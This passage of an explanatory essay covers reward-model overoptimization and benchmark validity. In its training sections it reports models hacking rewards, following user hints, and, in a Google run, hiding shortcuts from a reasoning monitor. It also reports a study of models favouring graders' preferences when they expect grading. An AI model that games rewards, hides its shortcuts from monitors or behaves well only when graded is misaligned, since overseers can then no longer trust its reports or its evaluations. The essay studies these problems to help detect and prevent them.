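| 10 | 1% | 1.6 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| 50 | 5% | 2.4 | 1.35 | 1.14 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.7 | 1.50 | 1.08 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 4.4 | 1.94 | −1.18 |

The same signal improves answers by about 0.9 with 10 candidates but makes them worse by about 1.2 with 1,000. The benefit peaks at around 50 candidates and disappears before 500, while the proxy score keeps rising.

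A correlation averages over outputs as they usually occur, but strong selection depends on the few with the highest scores. A developer who checked 100 random outputs would have about a 10% chance of seeing an exploit, whereas about 43% of outputs with proxy scores above 3 would be exploits. The average true value of these high-scoring outputs is a better measure than the correlation among them, which would look weak even for a good proxy because of range restriction.

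Reinforcement learning can damage the correlation more than best-of-n sampling can, because it changes how often the model produces each output. If an output that exploits the signal comes up during training, it can go from one in 1,000 answers to the usual answer.

### Overoptimization curves

Gao and colleagues measured how true quality changes as a model is optimized harder against a proxy. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of the labels to train smaller reward models as proxies. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

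They measured pressure by how far the optimized model $\pi$ had moved from the original model $\pi_0$, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$. If a model gives two answers equally often before training and gives the first one 90% of the time afterward, the divergence is 0.37 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). For best-of-n the divergence is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, which is 1.4 nats for 10 candidates and 5.9 for 1,000.

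With $d$ as the square root of the divergence, two formulas fitted the change in the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ describes how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ how strongly further optimization reduces that improvement. Both values differ by method. With the invented values $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, for example, the gold score in the best-of-n formula peaks at 1.25 when $d=2.5$, or about 1,400 candidates, and returns to its starting point at $d=5$. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 candidates, then tested it successfully on up to 60,000.

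The gold score would have kept rising with the proxy score if regressional failure had been the only problem and errors had been well behaved. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal failure, as the language model began to produce kinds of answers that the proxy had not learned to score. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$. More labels also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

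Later work found the same pattern in methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to human-written ones, and found that the reinforcement learning formula fitted the results well. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline in quality and may have made it worse, so excessive length can't be the whole explanation.

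These experiments leave out the errors people make when they are fooled, because the gold model is correct by definition. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. A reward model that perfectly predicted those human judgments would have rewarded the same trick.

### Heavy tails and correlated proxies

Developers often limit optimization by subtracting a penalty from the reward in proportion to the model's KL divergence from the original model. Thomas Kwa and colleagues showed in 2024 that this can fail if the proxy's errors have a heavy tail, meaning that huge errors are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. A model can then get an arbitrarily high proxy reward while barely diverging from the original model and performing no better than it.

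Suppose the chance that a proxy overrates an output by more than $t$ points is $1/t^2$, so that it overrates one output in a trillion by at least a million points. A model that gives such outputs once in 1,000 answers, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average proxy score by at least about 1,000. Its KL divergence from the original model is only about 0.02 nats, because 99.9% of its answers have hardly changed in probability. If proxy scores followed a standard bell curve instead, a divergence of 0.02 could raise the average by at most $\sqrt{2\times0.02}=0.2$.

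Kwa and colleagues also examined the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed errors, so their result is a warning about signals developers may use later. Light-tailed errors don't rule out the ordinary overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured.

In 2025 Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan proposed a definition of reward hacking based on correlation. They call a proxy correlated if it correlates positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that arise under a reference policy, such as the model before optimization. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing such a proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the reference policy. By this definition, choosing the best of 1,000 answers in the example above is reward hacking with a proxy whose correlation is 0.58.

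Their remedy replaces the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi_0(y)\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}-1\right)^2$$

If we measure both rewards in standard deviations under the reference policy, the change in true reward satisfies

$$\Delta_{\text{true}}\ \ge\ \frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta_{\text{proxy}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

We can see why by splitting the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and a remainder that is uncorrelated with it. Changing the policy can raise the remainder's average by at most the square root, so any larger increase in the proxy must come from a real improvement.

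Chi-squared divergence grows much faster than KL when a model concentrates on rare outputs. A model that always gives the one-in-1,000 exploit has a KL divergence of 6.9 and a chi-squared divergence of 999. In the heavy-tail example, the figures are 0.02 and about a million. For systems that act over many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues compare how often each policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. In four settings, including language-model training from human feedback, penalizing the chi-squared divergence between these frequencies prevented reward hacking better than the usual KL penalty did. However, the penalty is as large for a rare excellent answer as for an equally rare exploit, so it discourages both.

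### How much more labels help

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of more labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one. With $M$ human comparisons and a limit of $K$ on the KL divergence, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\;K)}$$

The real gain is limited by the number of labels or the amount of optimization, whichever is smaller. Extra labels go unused if there is little optimization, while optimizing further with few labels brings no more real gain and risks exploiting the proxy's mistakes.

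They tested the effect of the number of labels with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the best gold score it could reach with up to 8,192 candidates. For the smallest proxy, the formula accounted for 99.2% of the variation. A plain logarithm accounted for 99.0%, but a formula in which the gain is proportional to the number of labels accounted for only 57%. The pattern held when they added noise that reversed about a third of the labels.

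The result gives little hope of solving the problem with more labels, since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40%. It also suggests how to limit optimization pressure. Ten times as many labels justify roughly ten times as many candidates, because the divergence of best-of-n also grows with the logarithm of $n$. But the theory assumes that true rewards follow a bell curve. Its proof that the gain is achievable also uses an ideal proxy, which makes the best possible estimate from the labels and so would not have the exploits of the earlier example.

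### Traits that nobody rewarded

Optimization can also change behavior that the reward does not mention, even when the reward is exactly what the developer wants. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let $s$ be the amount of some trait in an output, and $\omega$ the factor by which one training step multiplies that output's probability. If each output keeps the same trait score, the average amount of the trait changes by

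$$\Delta T=\operatorname{Cov}(\omega,s)$$

For example, suppose half of a model's answers follow a hint from the user. If a training step makes those answers 10% more likely and the others 10% less likely, the covariance is 0.05 and the share of answers that follow the hint rises to 55%. The rise is the same whether following the hint caused the reward or merely accompanied it.

The researchers trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic problems and rewarded only correct answers. Most problems included a hint, an answer suggested by "another person", which was right between 10% and 90% of the time depending on the training run. They then tested the models on 512 questions with wrong hints. When the training hints had been right half the time, one of three runs produced a model that followed almost every wrong hint. When they had been right 75% or 90% of the time, two of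 three did. When they had been right 25% of the time or less, hints had almost no effect by the end of training. The arithmetic was not too hard, since a model trained without hints learned to answer 99% of the questions correctly. Following hints was probably an easier way to earn reward early in training.

Soubki and colleagues applied the same equation to 15 features of a second model's activations as it trained on word problems. In general, features that correlated positively with correct answers at the start became more active, and those that correlated negatively became less active. The equation's estimates of the changes between training steps had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured changes.

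The equation accounts for changes between two versions of a model but does not predict later changes, because the covariance itself changes during training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

### What reward models respond to

A reward model is supposed to measure how good an answer is, but its training shows only that its scores predict which answers people chose. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined what an open reward model had learned from about 160,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 Turbo marked each text for those two qualities and for 17 others that the reward model was not meant to learn, such as eloquence and positive sentiment. A regression then estimated how much each quality added to the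 score.

The reward model scored harmless texts 2.09 points higher than otherwise similar harmful ones, on a scale from about −8.5 to 6.2. Eloquence raised scores by 0.81. In an earlier version of the model, which had not been trained on these comparisons, the figures were −0.85 and 1.40, so training had moved the scores toward the intended qualities. But in 26% of pairs, the trained model still gave the higher score to the answer people had rejected, and rewriting answers in a more positive tone made such disagreements more likely. There is therefore some convergent evidence that the score reflects harmlessness, but the discriminant evidence is poor, because irrelevant features such as tone also affect the score.

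Some of the disagreements may be due to unreliable human labels. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human choice on 86% of the pairs where both versions of the reward model also agreed with it, but on only 34% of the pairs where both disagreed with it. The human choices in the second group may have been careless or ambiguous. Alternatively, GPT-4 Turbo and the reward model may share a preference that people don't have, which is the problem Campbell and Fiske identified with comparing similar methods.

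It is hard to tell what a reward model measures by inspecting its internals. The score is a weighted sum of the final activations, so a researcher can divide it exactly into contributions from the model's components. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) compares these contributions with how much the score changes when each component's activations are swapped between a preferred and a rejected answer. Across about 695 pairs, the rank correlation between the two measures was −0.26 in one reward model and −0.03 in another, so the components that seemed to contribute most were not generally the ones with the largest effects.

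### Does test accuracy predict a good trained model?

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of new comparisons in which it gives the better answer the higher score. Accuracy is evidence of predictive validity on answers someone else collected, but the developer wants to know how good a language model will be after training on the scores.

In 2025 researchers at the Allen Institute for AI published RewardBench 2, a test on which reward models scored about 20 points lower on average than on the original RewardBench. Accuracy on the new test correlated strongly with results in best-of-n sampling but was a weaker guide to results in reinforcement learning. There, reward models with low accuracy gave poor results, but high accuracy didn't guarantee good ones, especially when the reward model and the language model came from different base models.

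Noam Razin and colleagues proved in 2025 that even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a language model very slowly if it gives nearly equal scores to the answers the language model is likely to write. Suppose a language model usually writes answer A or B and almost never C, and that C is the best and A the worst. One reward model scores A, B and C at 0.50, 0.51 and 1.00. Its ranking is perfect, but training moves the language model only slowly from A to B because their scores are so close, and C comes up too rarely for its high score to have much effect. A second reward model scores them at 0, 1 and 0.5. It wrongly ranks B above C, but the large gap between A and B quickly trains the language model to write B instead of A. In experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters, less accurate reward models sometimes trained better language models.

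Razin and colleagues also showed that a reward model can work well for one language model and badly for another, because the two language models write different answers. An accuracy figure computed without reference to the language model being trained cannot capture this difference. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that proxy reward models with equal error on held-out comparisons withstand optimization about equally well.

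### A penalty on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking, such as a plan to cheat a software test instead of fixing the program. Reading the reasoning is useful as long as the model's shortcuts appear in it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives Google's account of a training run that accidentally penalized the model for shortcuts in this reasoning.

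According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the run, while signs of hacking in its solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

A monitor that read the reasoning perfectly could therefore have caught about 89% of shortcuts at first but only 64% later. If the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, as the signs of them did, the number that the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled, while the number it mentioned fell by about a tenth, which a developer who watched only the reasoning would have seen as an improvement.

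A model can avoid a penalty on talk of shortcuts either by no longer taking them or by no longer mentioning them. In a comparable run that excluded the reasoning from the penalty, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in mentions in the penalized run. The penalized run was a single small one, unconnected to any production model, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

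### If every training signal is a proxy

Developers can train only on proxies for quality, yet models trained on human preferences are much more useful than the raw models they started from. Some proxies also improve behavior beyond the training tasks. OpenAI researchers reported in 2026 that rewarding traits such as truthfulness improved results on several alignment benchmarks. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, replicated this on the open model GPT-OSS-20B, including in subject areas left out of training, but found much weaker effects on other models. They suspect that their training data was not good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve.

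The reply is correct, and the overoptimization curves support it because they rise before they fall. Developers still have to stay on the rising part, and their main tools for this are limits on optimization pressure, fresh labels and repeated checks.

Limiting optimization can prevent the decline but does not improve the signal. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early. At any given KL divergence, the gold score was the same with the penalty as without it, though they caution that this may depend on their training settings. A developer also needs some measure of the true outcome to know where to stop, because the proxy score keeps rising after the true outcome has peaked.

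Fresh labels improve the signal where the model now needs it. The developer collects new comparisons of the model's current answers, retrains the reward model, and continues. People would mark down an exploit once it became common enough to appear in the comparisons. If each of $k$ rounds covers an equal share of the distance $d$, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts a final gold score of

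$$d(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k)$$

With invented values of $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0.2$ and $d=10$, using four rounds instead of one raises it from 5.4 to 8.2. This assumes that the coefficients stay the same in every round, and Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail if the rounds become too short. Fresh labels don't remove the regressional part of the problem, and they can't help where the labelers are fooled, as with the robotic hand.

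Repeated checks can reveal a change that the reward does not show. Soubki and colleagues recommend tracking unwanted traits throughout training, and a periodic test with wrong hints would have exposed the models that relied on the hints. They also suggest subtracting a penalty for the trait from the reward. But this turns the check into another training signal, and Google's run shows that such a signal can improve while the behavior gets worse. A developer who penalizes a trait also needs a held-out detector, which is a second measure of the trait that is not used in training.

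Even a held-out test can mislead if the model behaves well because it infers what a grader wants. To measure this tendency, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of a model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, graders reward a certain style of code while OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. The difference in how often the two copies use the style shows how much the model favors the graders' preference over the leadership's. The difference was 86 points for an open model trained to hack its rewards and 33 for the unmodified version, as expected if the method works.

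The researchers applied it to several versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run aimed at capabilities, before any safety training. The tendency to side with the grader grew as reinforcement learning went on. They also tested honesty with a task that the model could complete only by breaking a promise not to use a certain tool. Whether the documents implied that graders reward honesty or completing the task at all costs made little difference for an early version but a large difference for a late one. A good score from the late version would therefore be weak evidence of how it behaves when it expects no grading. Højmark and colleagues recommend testing for this during training, because a well-behaved model and one that merely follows its grader can look identical when graded.

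## Benchmark scores as forecasts and as measures of ability

Developers compare finished models mainly by their benchmark scores. GSM8K, which OpenAI researchers published in 2021, is a benchmark of school word problems that take several steps of basic arithmetic. If a model solves 95% of them, one reader may conclude that it will do well on other school problems, and another may conclude that it can reason. The forecast about school problems needs much less evidence than the claim about reasoning.

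### The evidence each claim needs

For Salaudeen and colleagues, the evidence a conclusion needs depends on how far it goes beyond what was measured. The conclusion closest to the measurement is that a model will do similarly well on more problems of the same kind. That conclusion is justified only if the test covers the same topics and levels of difficulty as the new problems, and the result holds in other formats. A test can fail either condition. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) cites studies in which paraphrasing questions, or changing the names in arithmetic problems, sharply changed models' scores.

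To use GSM8K scores to predict how well a model will do a different task, such as checking invoices, a developer needs evidence that models with higher scores make fewer mistakes on that task. The developer doesn't need to know which ability explains the relationship. But if nobody can yet measure performance on invoices, the developer has to rely on a construct, mathematical reasoning, and separately support the claims that GSM8K measures it and that checking invoices depends on it.

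The claim that a model can reason about mathematics requires convergent and discriminant evidence. Kearns gives the example of MATH, a set of competition problems, and FrontierMath, a much harder set. If both measure mathematical skill, a model that scores above average on one should also do so on the other. But if MATH scores predict results on history trivia just as well, they are not evidence of a specifically mathematical ability.

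Salaudeen and colleagues apply this approach to GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts wrote the questions, so a high score is reasonable evidence that a model can answer others like them. To claim that the model can answer scientific questions in general, someone would have to show that GPQA scores predict results on other tests, such as graduate program exams. The score is even weaker evidence of general reasoning, because a model might have reached it by recalling memorized knowledge. The advantage of this approach is that a benchmark that fails as a measure of reasoning can still support a narrower claim.

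### A review of 445 benchmarks

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) checked how often benchmark makers supply such evidence. They started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 in the proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A search of titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" narrowed these to 2,189. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini screened these down to 522, and 29 experts then selected the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

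For each article, a reviewer answered a fixed list of questions about what the benchmark was supposed to measure, its tasks, its scoring and its makers' claims. The team had 46 of the articles reviewed twice. Agreement between the two reviews averaged 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the shares below are approximate.

About 78% of the articles defined what they set out to measure. Nearly half of those definitions concerned a contested idea, such as harmlessness, so about 41% of all the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. About 12% took their tasks only from readily available data, and 17% drew at least some tasks at random from a defined range. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Although 53% offered some evidence of construct validity, only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

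Poor sampling can make even a simple forecast unreliable. The AIME, an American school mathematics competition, does not allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will handle large numbers. Scores reported without standard errors can also mislead. If one model solves 80 of 100 problems and another solves 76 of a different 100, the gap of 4 percentage points is smaller than its standard error of about 6, so it is weak evidence that the higher-scoring model is better.

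Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Benchmark developers should define what they want to measure, choose tasks that represent all of it, and keep other skills from affecting the score. They should acknowledge the limits of reused data and prepare for contamination, where test questions end up in a model's training data. They should also compare models statistically, analyze the errors models make, and explain why the benchmark is a valid measure.

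GSM8K does fairly well by these standards. Its makers wrote new problems, described what the problems covered, and reported the variation between repeated runs. But the problems require reading comprehension as well as reasoning, and nobody separated the two. Models also do significantly worse on a newer set of similar problems, probably because some of the originals were in their training data. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid for grade-school mathematics but want a clearer argument for any conclusion about "logical reasoning".

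The review leaves out benchmarks that AI companies release without going through a conference, and these may be better or worse. It also describes only what the articles reported. A benchmark whose makers ran no statistical test may still forecast well, and the only way to find out is to compare its scores with an outcome.

### Exam questions and patient records

Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison for medicine in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*. Sixty of the 100 most cited papers on medical language models relied on public benchmarks made from medical exams. Examiners refined these exams over decades by observing people. A person who passes usually has other skills that a doctor needs, but there is no strong reason to assume the same of a model.

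The researchers tested MedQA, a multiple-choice benchmark drawn from the US medical licensing exam, using questions whose correct answer was a drug or a diagnosis. For each question, they found ten notes in a large hospital's records in which a doctor had recorded that drug or diagnosis in the assessment and plan. They asked seven models to make the same decisions from the notes.

| Model | Accuracy on MedQA | Accuracy on patient cases | Accuracy on cases matched to questions the model got right |
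|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% |

Across the seven models, the correlation between the first two columns of figures is about −0.06. Excluding GPT-4, which often gave no answer on the hospital notes, the correlation is 0.18. Seven models are too few for a firm estimate, but someone choosing among them by MedQA score would have gained almost nothing.

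Alaa and colleagues expected the last column to approach 100% if MedQA were perfectly valid. That standard is too strict for a forecast, because a benchmark could rank models correctly even if real cases were harder for all of them. Comparing the last two columns is fairer. Each model scored between 1 and 14 percentage points higher on cases matched to questions it had answered correctly than on cases in general, so the exam questions were somewhat informative.

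The poor match probably has several causes. MedQA supplies a list of possible answers, and the models did worse as the researchers lengthened that list. Its patient descriptions contain little beyond what the answer requires, whereas hospital notes are full of irrelevant detail. It also has too many questions about diagnosis and too few about treatment. Some of the mismatch may come from the study itself, since two cases can involve the same drug and otherwise have little in common.

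Alaa and colleagues want hospitals to test public benchmarks against their own records and publish only the measures of validity, which would keep patient data private. Researchers could then rank benchmarks by these measures, as they now rank models. Although the paper's title calls for construct validity, this would produce mainly predictive evidence, which may be enough for a hospital choosing a model.

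### Passing tests and satisfying maintainers

In software, researchers can compare a benchmark more directly with the work it represents. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 reported problems from open-source projects. A model writes a patch, or change to the code, and automated tests check whether it works. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the AI evaluation group METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project's code, to review 296 AI-written patches for three of the projects. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

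The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years earlier, and approved only 68% of them. Maintainers evidently disagree with one another or change their standards. METR therefore divided the approval rates for AI patches by 0.68, so that a rate of 34% became 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' approval rate was still on average 24 percentage points below the automated score, and they would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of the rejected patches were badly written, some broke other parts of the program, and some did not fix the problem.

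Each model had one attempt and no feedback, while a human developer would normally revise the patch, so METR does not conclude that the models were unable to satisfy maintainers. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, and the gap may have changed since. Approvals also rose more slowly than test scores from one model to the next, but this difference was not statistically significant among models that were the best when released.

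A score of 60% on this benchmark therefore doesn't mean that a model can resolve 60% of real software problems. Scores may still be a good guide to which model is better. If maintainers had approved exactly half of each model's passing patches, the correlation between test scores and approvals would have been perfect. An employer can pick the best coding model from an accurate ranking, but deciding how many programmers to keep also requires knowing what share of real problems the model can resolve.

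### The general factor

Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, even when their subjects have little in common. The research group Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 between those in different categories. Ilić and Gignac's 2024 study, which Kearns describes, found an average correlation of 0.73 in a sample of 591 models.

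Researchers summarize such a pattern statistically with a factor, an unobserved quantity that would account for the correlations if it influenced every score. Finding a factor does not establish what it is. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90% for five benchmarks, but from only 19 models. The general factor in human intelligence tests typically accounts for 40% to 60%.

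The general factor is useful for forecasting. Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which allows comparison between models that were never run on the same benchmarks. A company could use the index to guess which of two models will do better at an untested task without a theory of what the index measures, much as the employer used the block test.

The same pattern weakens claims about particular abilities. By Campbell and Fiske's reasoning, two mathematics benchmarks should correlate clearly more with each other than with benchmarks in other subjects, and the difference between 0.79 and 0.68 is small. To see how little may be left over, suppose that a mathematics benchmark $M$ and a test of textbook algebra $A$ correlate 0.79, and that each correlates 0.85 with a general score $G$. The correlation between $M$ and $A$ among models with the same general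 score is

$$r_{MA\cdot G}=\frac{r_{MA}-r_{MG}\,r_{AG}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{MG}^2)(1-r_{AG}^2)}}=\frac{0.79-0.85^2}{1-0.85^2}\approx0.24$$

In this example, the mathematics benchmark forecasts algebra well mostly because of what it shares with every other benchmark. A poetry benchmark with the same correlation to $G$ would forecast algebra nearly as well.

General ability is also less useful for choosing between similar models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* notes that correlations are higher when the models come from a wide span of years, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. Two current models usually differ much less. Epoch's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* also reports signs of a second, much smaller factor. Models high on this factor did well at tasks that require acting over many steps but worse at vision and mathematics. Its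 size was only borderline significant, but if it is real, two models with the same general score can differ in mathematics.

A benchmark should therefore have to forecast better than simpler information does. Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026), in *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems*, asked Claude Opus 5.5 to estimate AI systems' scores on various benchmarks without showing it any results. On benchmarks older than its training data, its estimates accounted for 50% to 89% of the differences between systems. On eight newer benchmarks, when it saw no sample questions, its estimates ranked the systems little better than their release dates did. A release date is easy to look up, so it makes a good minimum standard for any forecast.

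*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) examines whether scores on tests of common sense improve forecasts for new families of models once model size and results on more general benchmarks are known. Researchers have revised several of these tests to remove faulty questions, but the revised versions ranked models much as the originals had and did not forecast substantially better. Benchmarks that more closely resemble the work being predicted may help more. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports that, in most comparisons, benchmarks for specific occupations predicted results on GDPval, a test made up of tasks from paid jobs, at least as well as generic benchmarks did. The study covered only ten models.

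### Separating ability from model size

Larger models do better at nearly everything, so the general factor could reflect only size. Kearns tested this with 4,395 open models and 19 groups of tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark whose tasks range from logical formulas to sarcasm.

The usual factor model in psychology is

$$x=Lf+e$$

where $x$ is the list of a model's scores, $f$ its unobserved abilities, $L$ a table of how much each ability affects each score, and $e$ the error. Nothing in this equation represents size. Suppose that arithmetic and sarcasm are unrelated skills, but that size has a correlation of 0.8 with each. Scores on the two will then correlate $0.8\times0.8=0.64$, and a factor model will attribute this to a shared ability. People have no equivalent of a parameter count, so psychologists seldom face the problem in this form.

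Computer scientists use a different method, called observational scaling laws. They compress the scores into a few weighted sums, known as principal components, which capture as much of the variation as possible. They then treat these sums as abilities and use them to predict results on other tasks, along an S-shaped curve. This in effect sets $e$ to zero, so if a model keeps getting a benchmark's unusual answer format wrong, the mistakes count as a lack of ability.

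Kearns's structured capabilities model combines the two methods. It first converts each score to a scale without a floor or a ceiling:

$$y=\log\frac{x-c}{1-x}$$

Here $c$ is the score from guessing. On a test with four choices, $c$ is 0.25, and a score of 0.70 becomes $\log(0.45/0.30)$, or about 0.41. (The full version has two further constants for each test, which set its difficulty and how sharply it separates models.) Size then influences abilities, and abilities influence the converted scores, with room for error at both steps:

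$$f=w\log n+u\qquad\qquad y=Lf+e$$

The number of parameters is $n$, $w$ describes how strongly each ability depends on size, and $u$ is the part of a model's ability that its size does not predict.

The plain factor model produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation that the scores shared and rose with model size. The combined model produced three sizeable factors, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. A version that converted the scores but left size out split the dominant factor in almost the same way, so the conversion probably caused most of the split, though Kearns takes the split as evidence that the dominant factor was a stand-in for size. Kearns also found that the average correlation between groups of tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after removing what size predicts. Parameter count therefore explains some of the general factor but leaves much of it unexplained,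 and the remainder may reflect training data, training methods or a real general ability.

To compare forecasts, Kearns left out one group of tasks at a time and estimated models' abilities from the other 18. Kearns used the lower-scoring 80% of models to learn how these abilities relate to the omitted tasks, then predicted the scores of the top 20%. The average squared error was 3.56 using size alone, 1.47 for observational scaling laws and 1.16 for the combined model. Abilities estimated from other tasks clearly forecast scores better than size does. The combined model's advantage over observational scaling laws was not statistically significant, and most of it came from one group of tasks, about sequences of events. Without that group, the error is 0.99 for observational scaling laws and 0.89 for the combined model.

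Kearns calls the three factors construct-valid estimates, "as far as we can estimate" from these tasks. That is generous, because Kearns derived the factors from the data and then interpreted them by looking at which tasks each one affected. A stronger test would be to name the abilities in advance and check whether new tasks group as expected. Ilić and Gignac tried this with a theory of human abilities and could not get the proposed abilities to fit.

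### Single answers and repeated success

A forecast can also go wrong when the user needs a different kind of success from the one the benchmark measures. Accuracy usually means the chance of getting one question right on one try, but a company that automates its invoices needs the model to be right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures this reliability with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions are grouped into 136 families of four close variants. Under the strict rule, a model passes a family only if it answers each variant correctly on all four tries, which takes 16 correct answers.

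The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. Under the strict rule, they passed 86% of the families on average. The strict rule also widened the gap between models, with Claude Opus 5.5 trailing GPT-6.2 Astra by 29.4 percentage points, compared with 6.6 on single tries.

Much of this drop is arithmetic, since a model with an independent 97% chance of getting each answer right would get 16 in a row right only 61% of the time ($0.97^{16}$). The best models do better than this because their mistakes are concentrated on a few questions. GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% of its single tries right and had a 97.5% chance of answering a question correctly four times in a row. It gets a given question right either almost every time or almost never, so repeating questions barely lowers its score. It passed only 92.4% of families, mainly because consistently missing one question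 is enough to fail a family. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions they never got right and half from questions they got right only sometimes.

The figures also don't show how often models fail at easy work in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of several earlier models had got it wrong. They also dropped a family of questions if fewer than three of four people had solved its original question. Individual people still got only 91% of the remaining originals right, which is below the best models' scores. Nobody tested whether people would pass the strict rule.

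The pattern of mistakes is more informative about what the scores measure. On the families that involve mathematics and following procedures, the best model passed 98% under the strict rule. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers across all the models. Human and model accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.64 across 19 types of question, so the types that people found harder tended to be easier for the models. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, and the models did badly at counting objects, which people find easy. This is a problem for anyone who, like Freiesleben, would start from a theory of human abilities to design benchmarks for models.

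In 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise, and missed the detail that the researchers had changed. A score on standard puzzles would not distinguish this habit from reasoning. Scores also depend on how much reasoning the model is set to do. When the researchers lowered Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its strict score on mathematics and procedures fell from 97.5% to 55.1%. A forecast from a benchmark therefore applies to a model with particular settings.

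### Whether full validation is worth the cost

Critics worry that requiring construct validity for every benchmark would stall useful evaluation. Researchers have argued for over a century about what intelligence tests measure, and a developer who has to choose a model this week cannot wait for a similar debate about benchmarks to be settled. Robert Lissitz and Karen Samuelsen similarly argued in 2007 that educational testers will undervalue a test's practical usefulness if they treat every question about it as a question about constructs.

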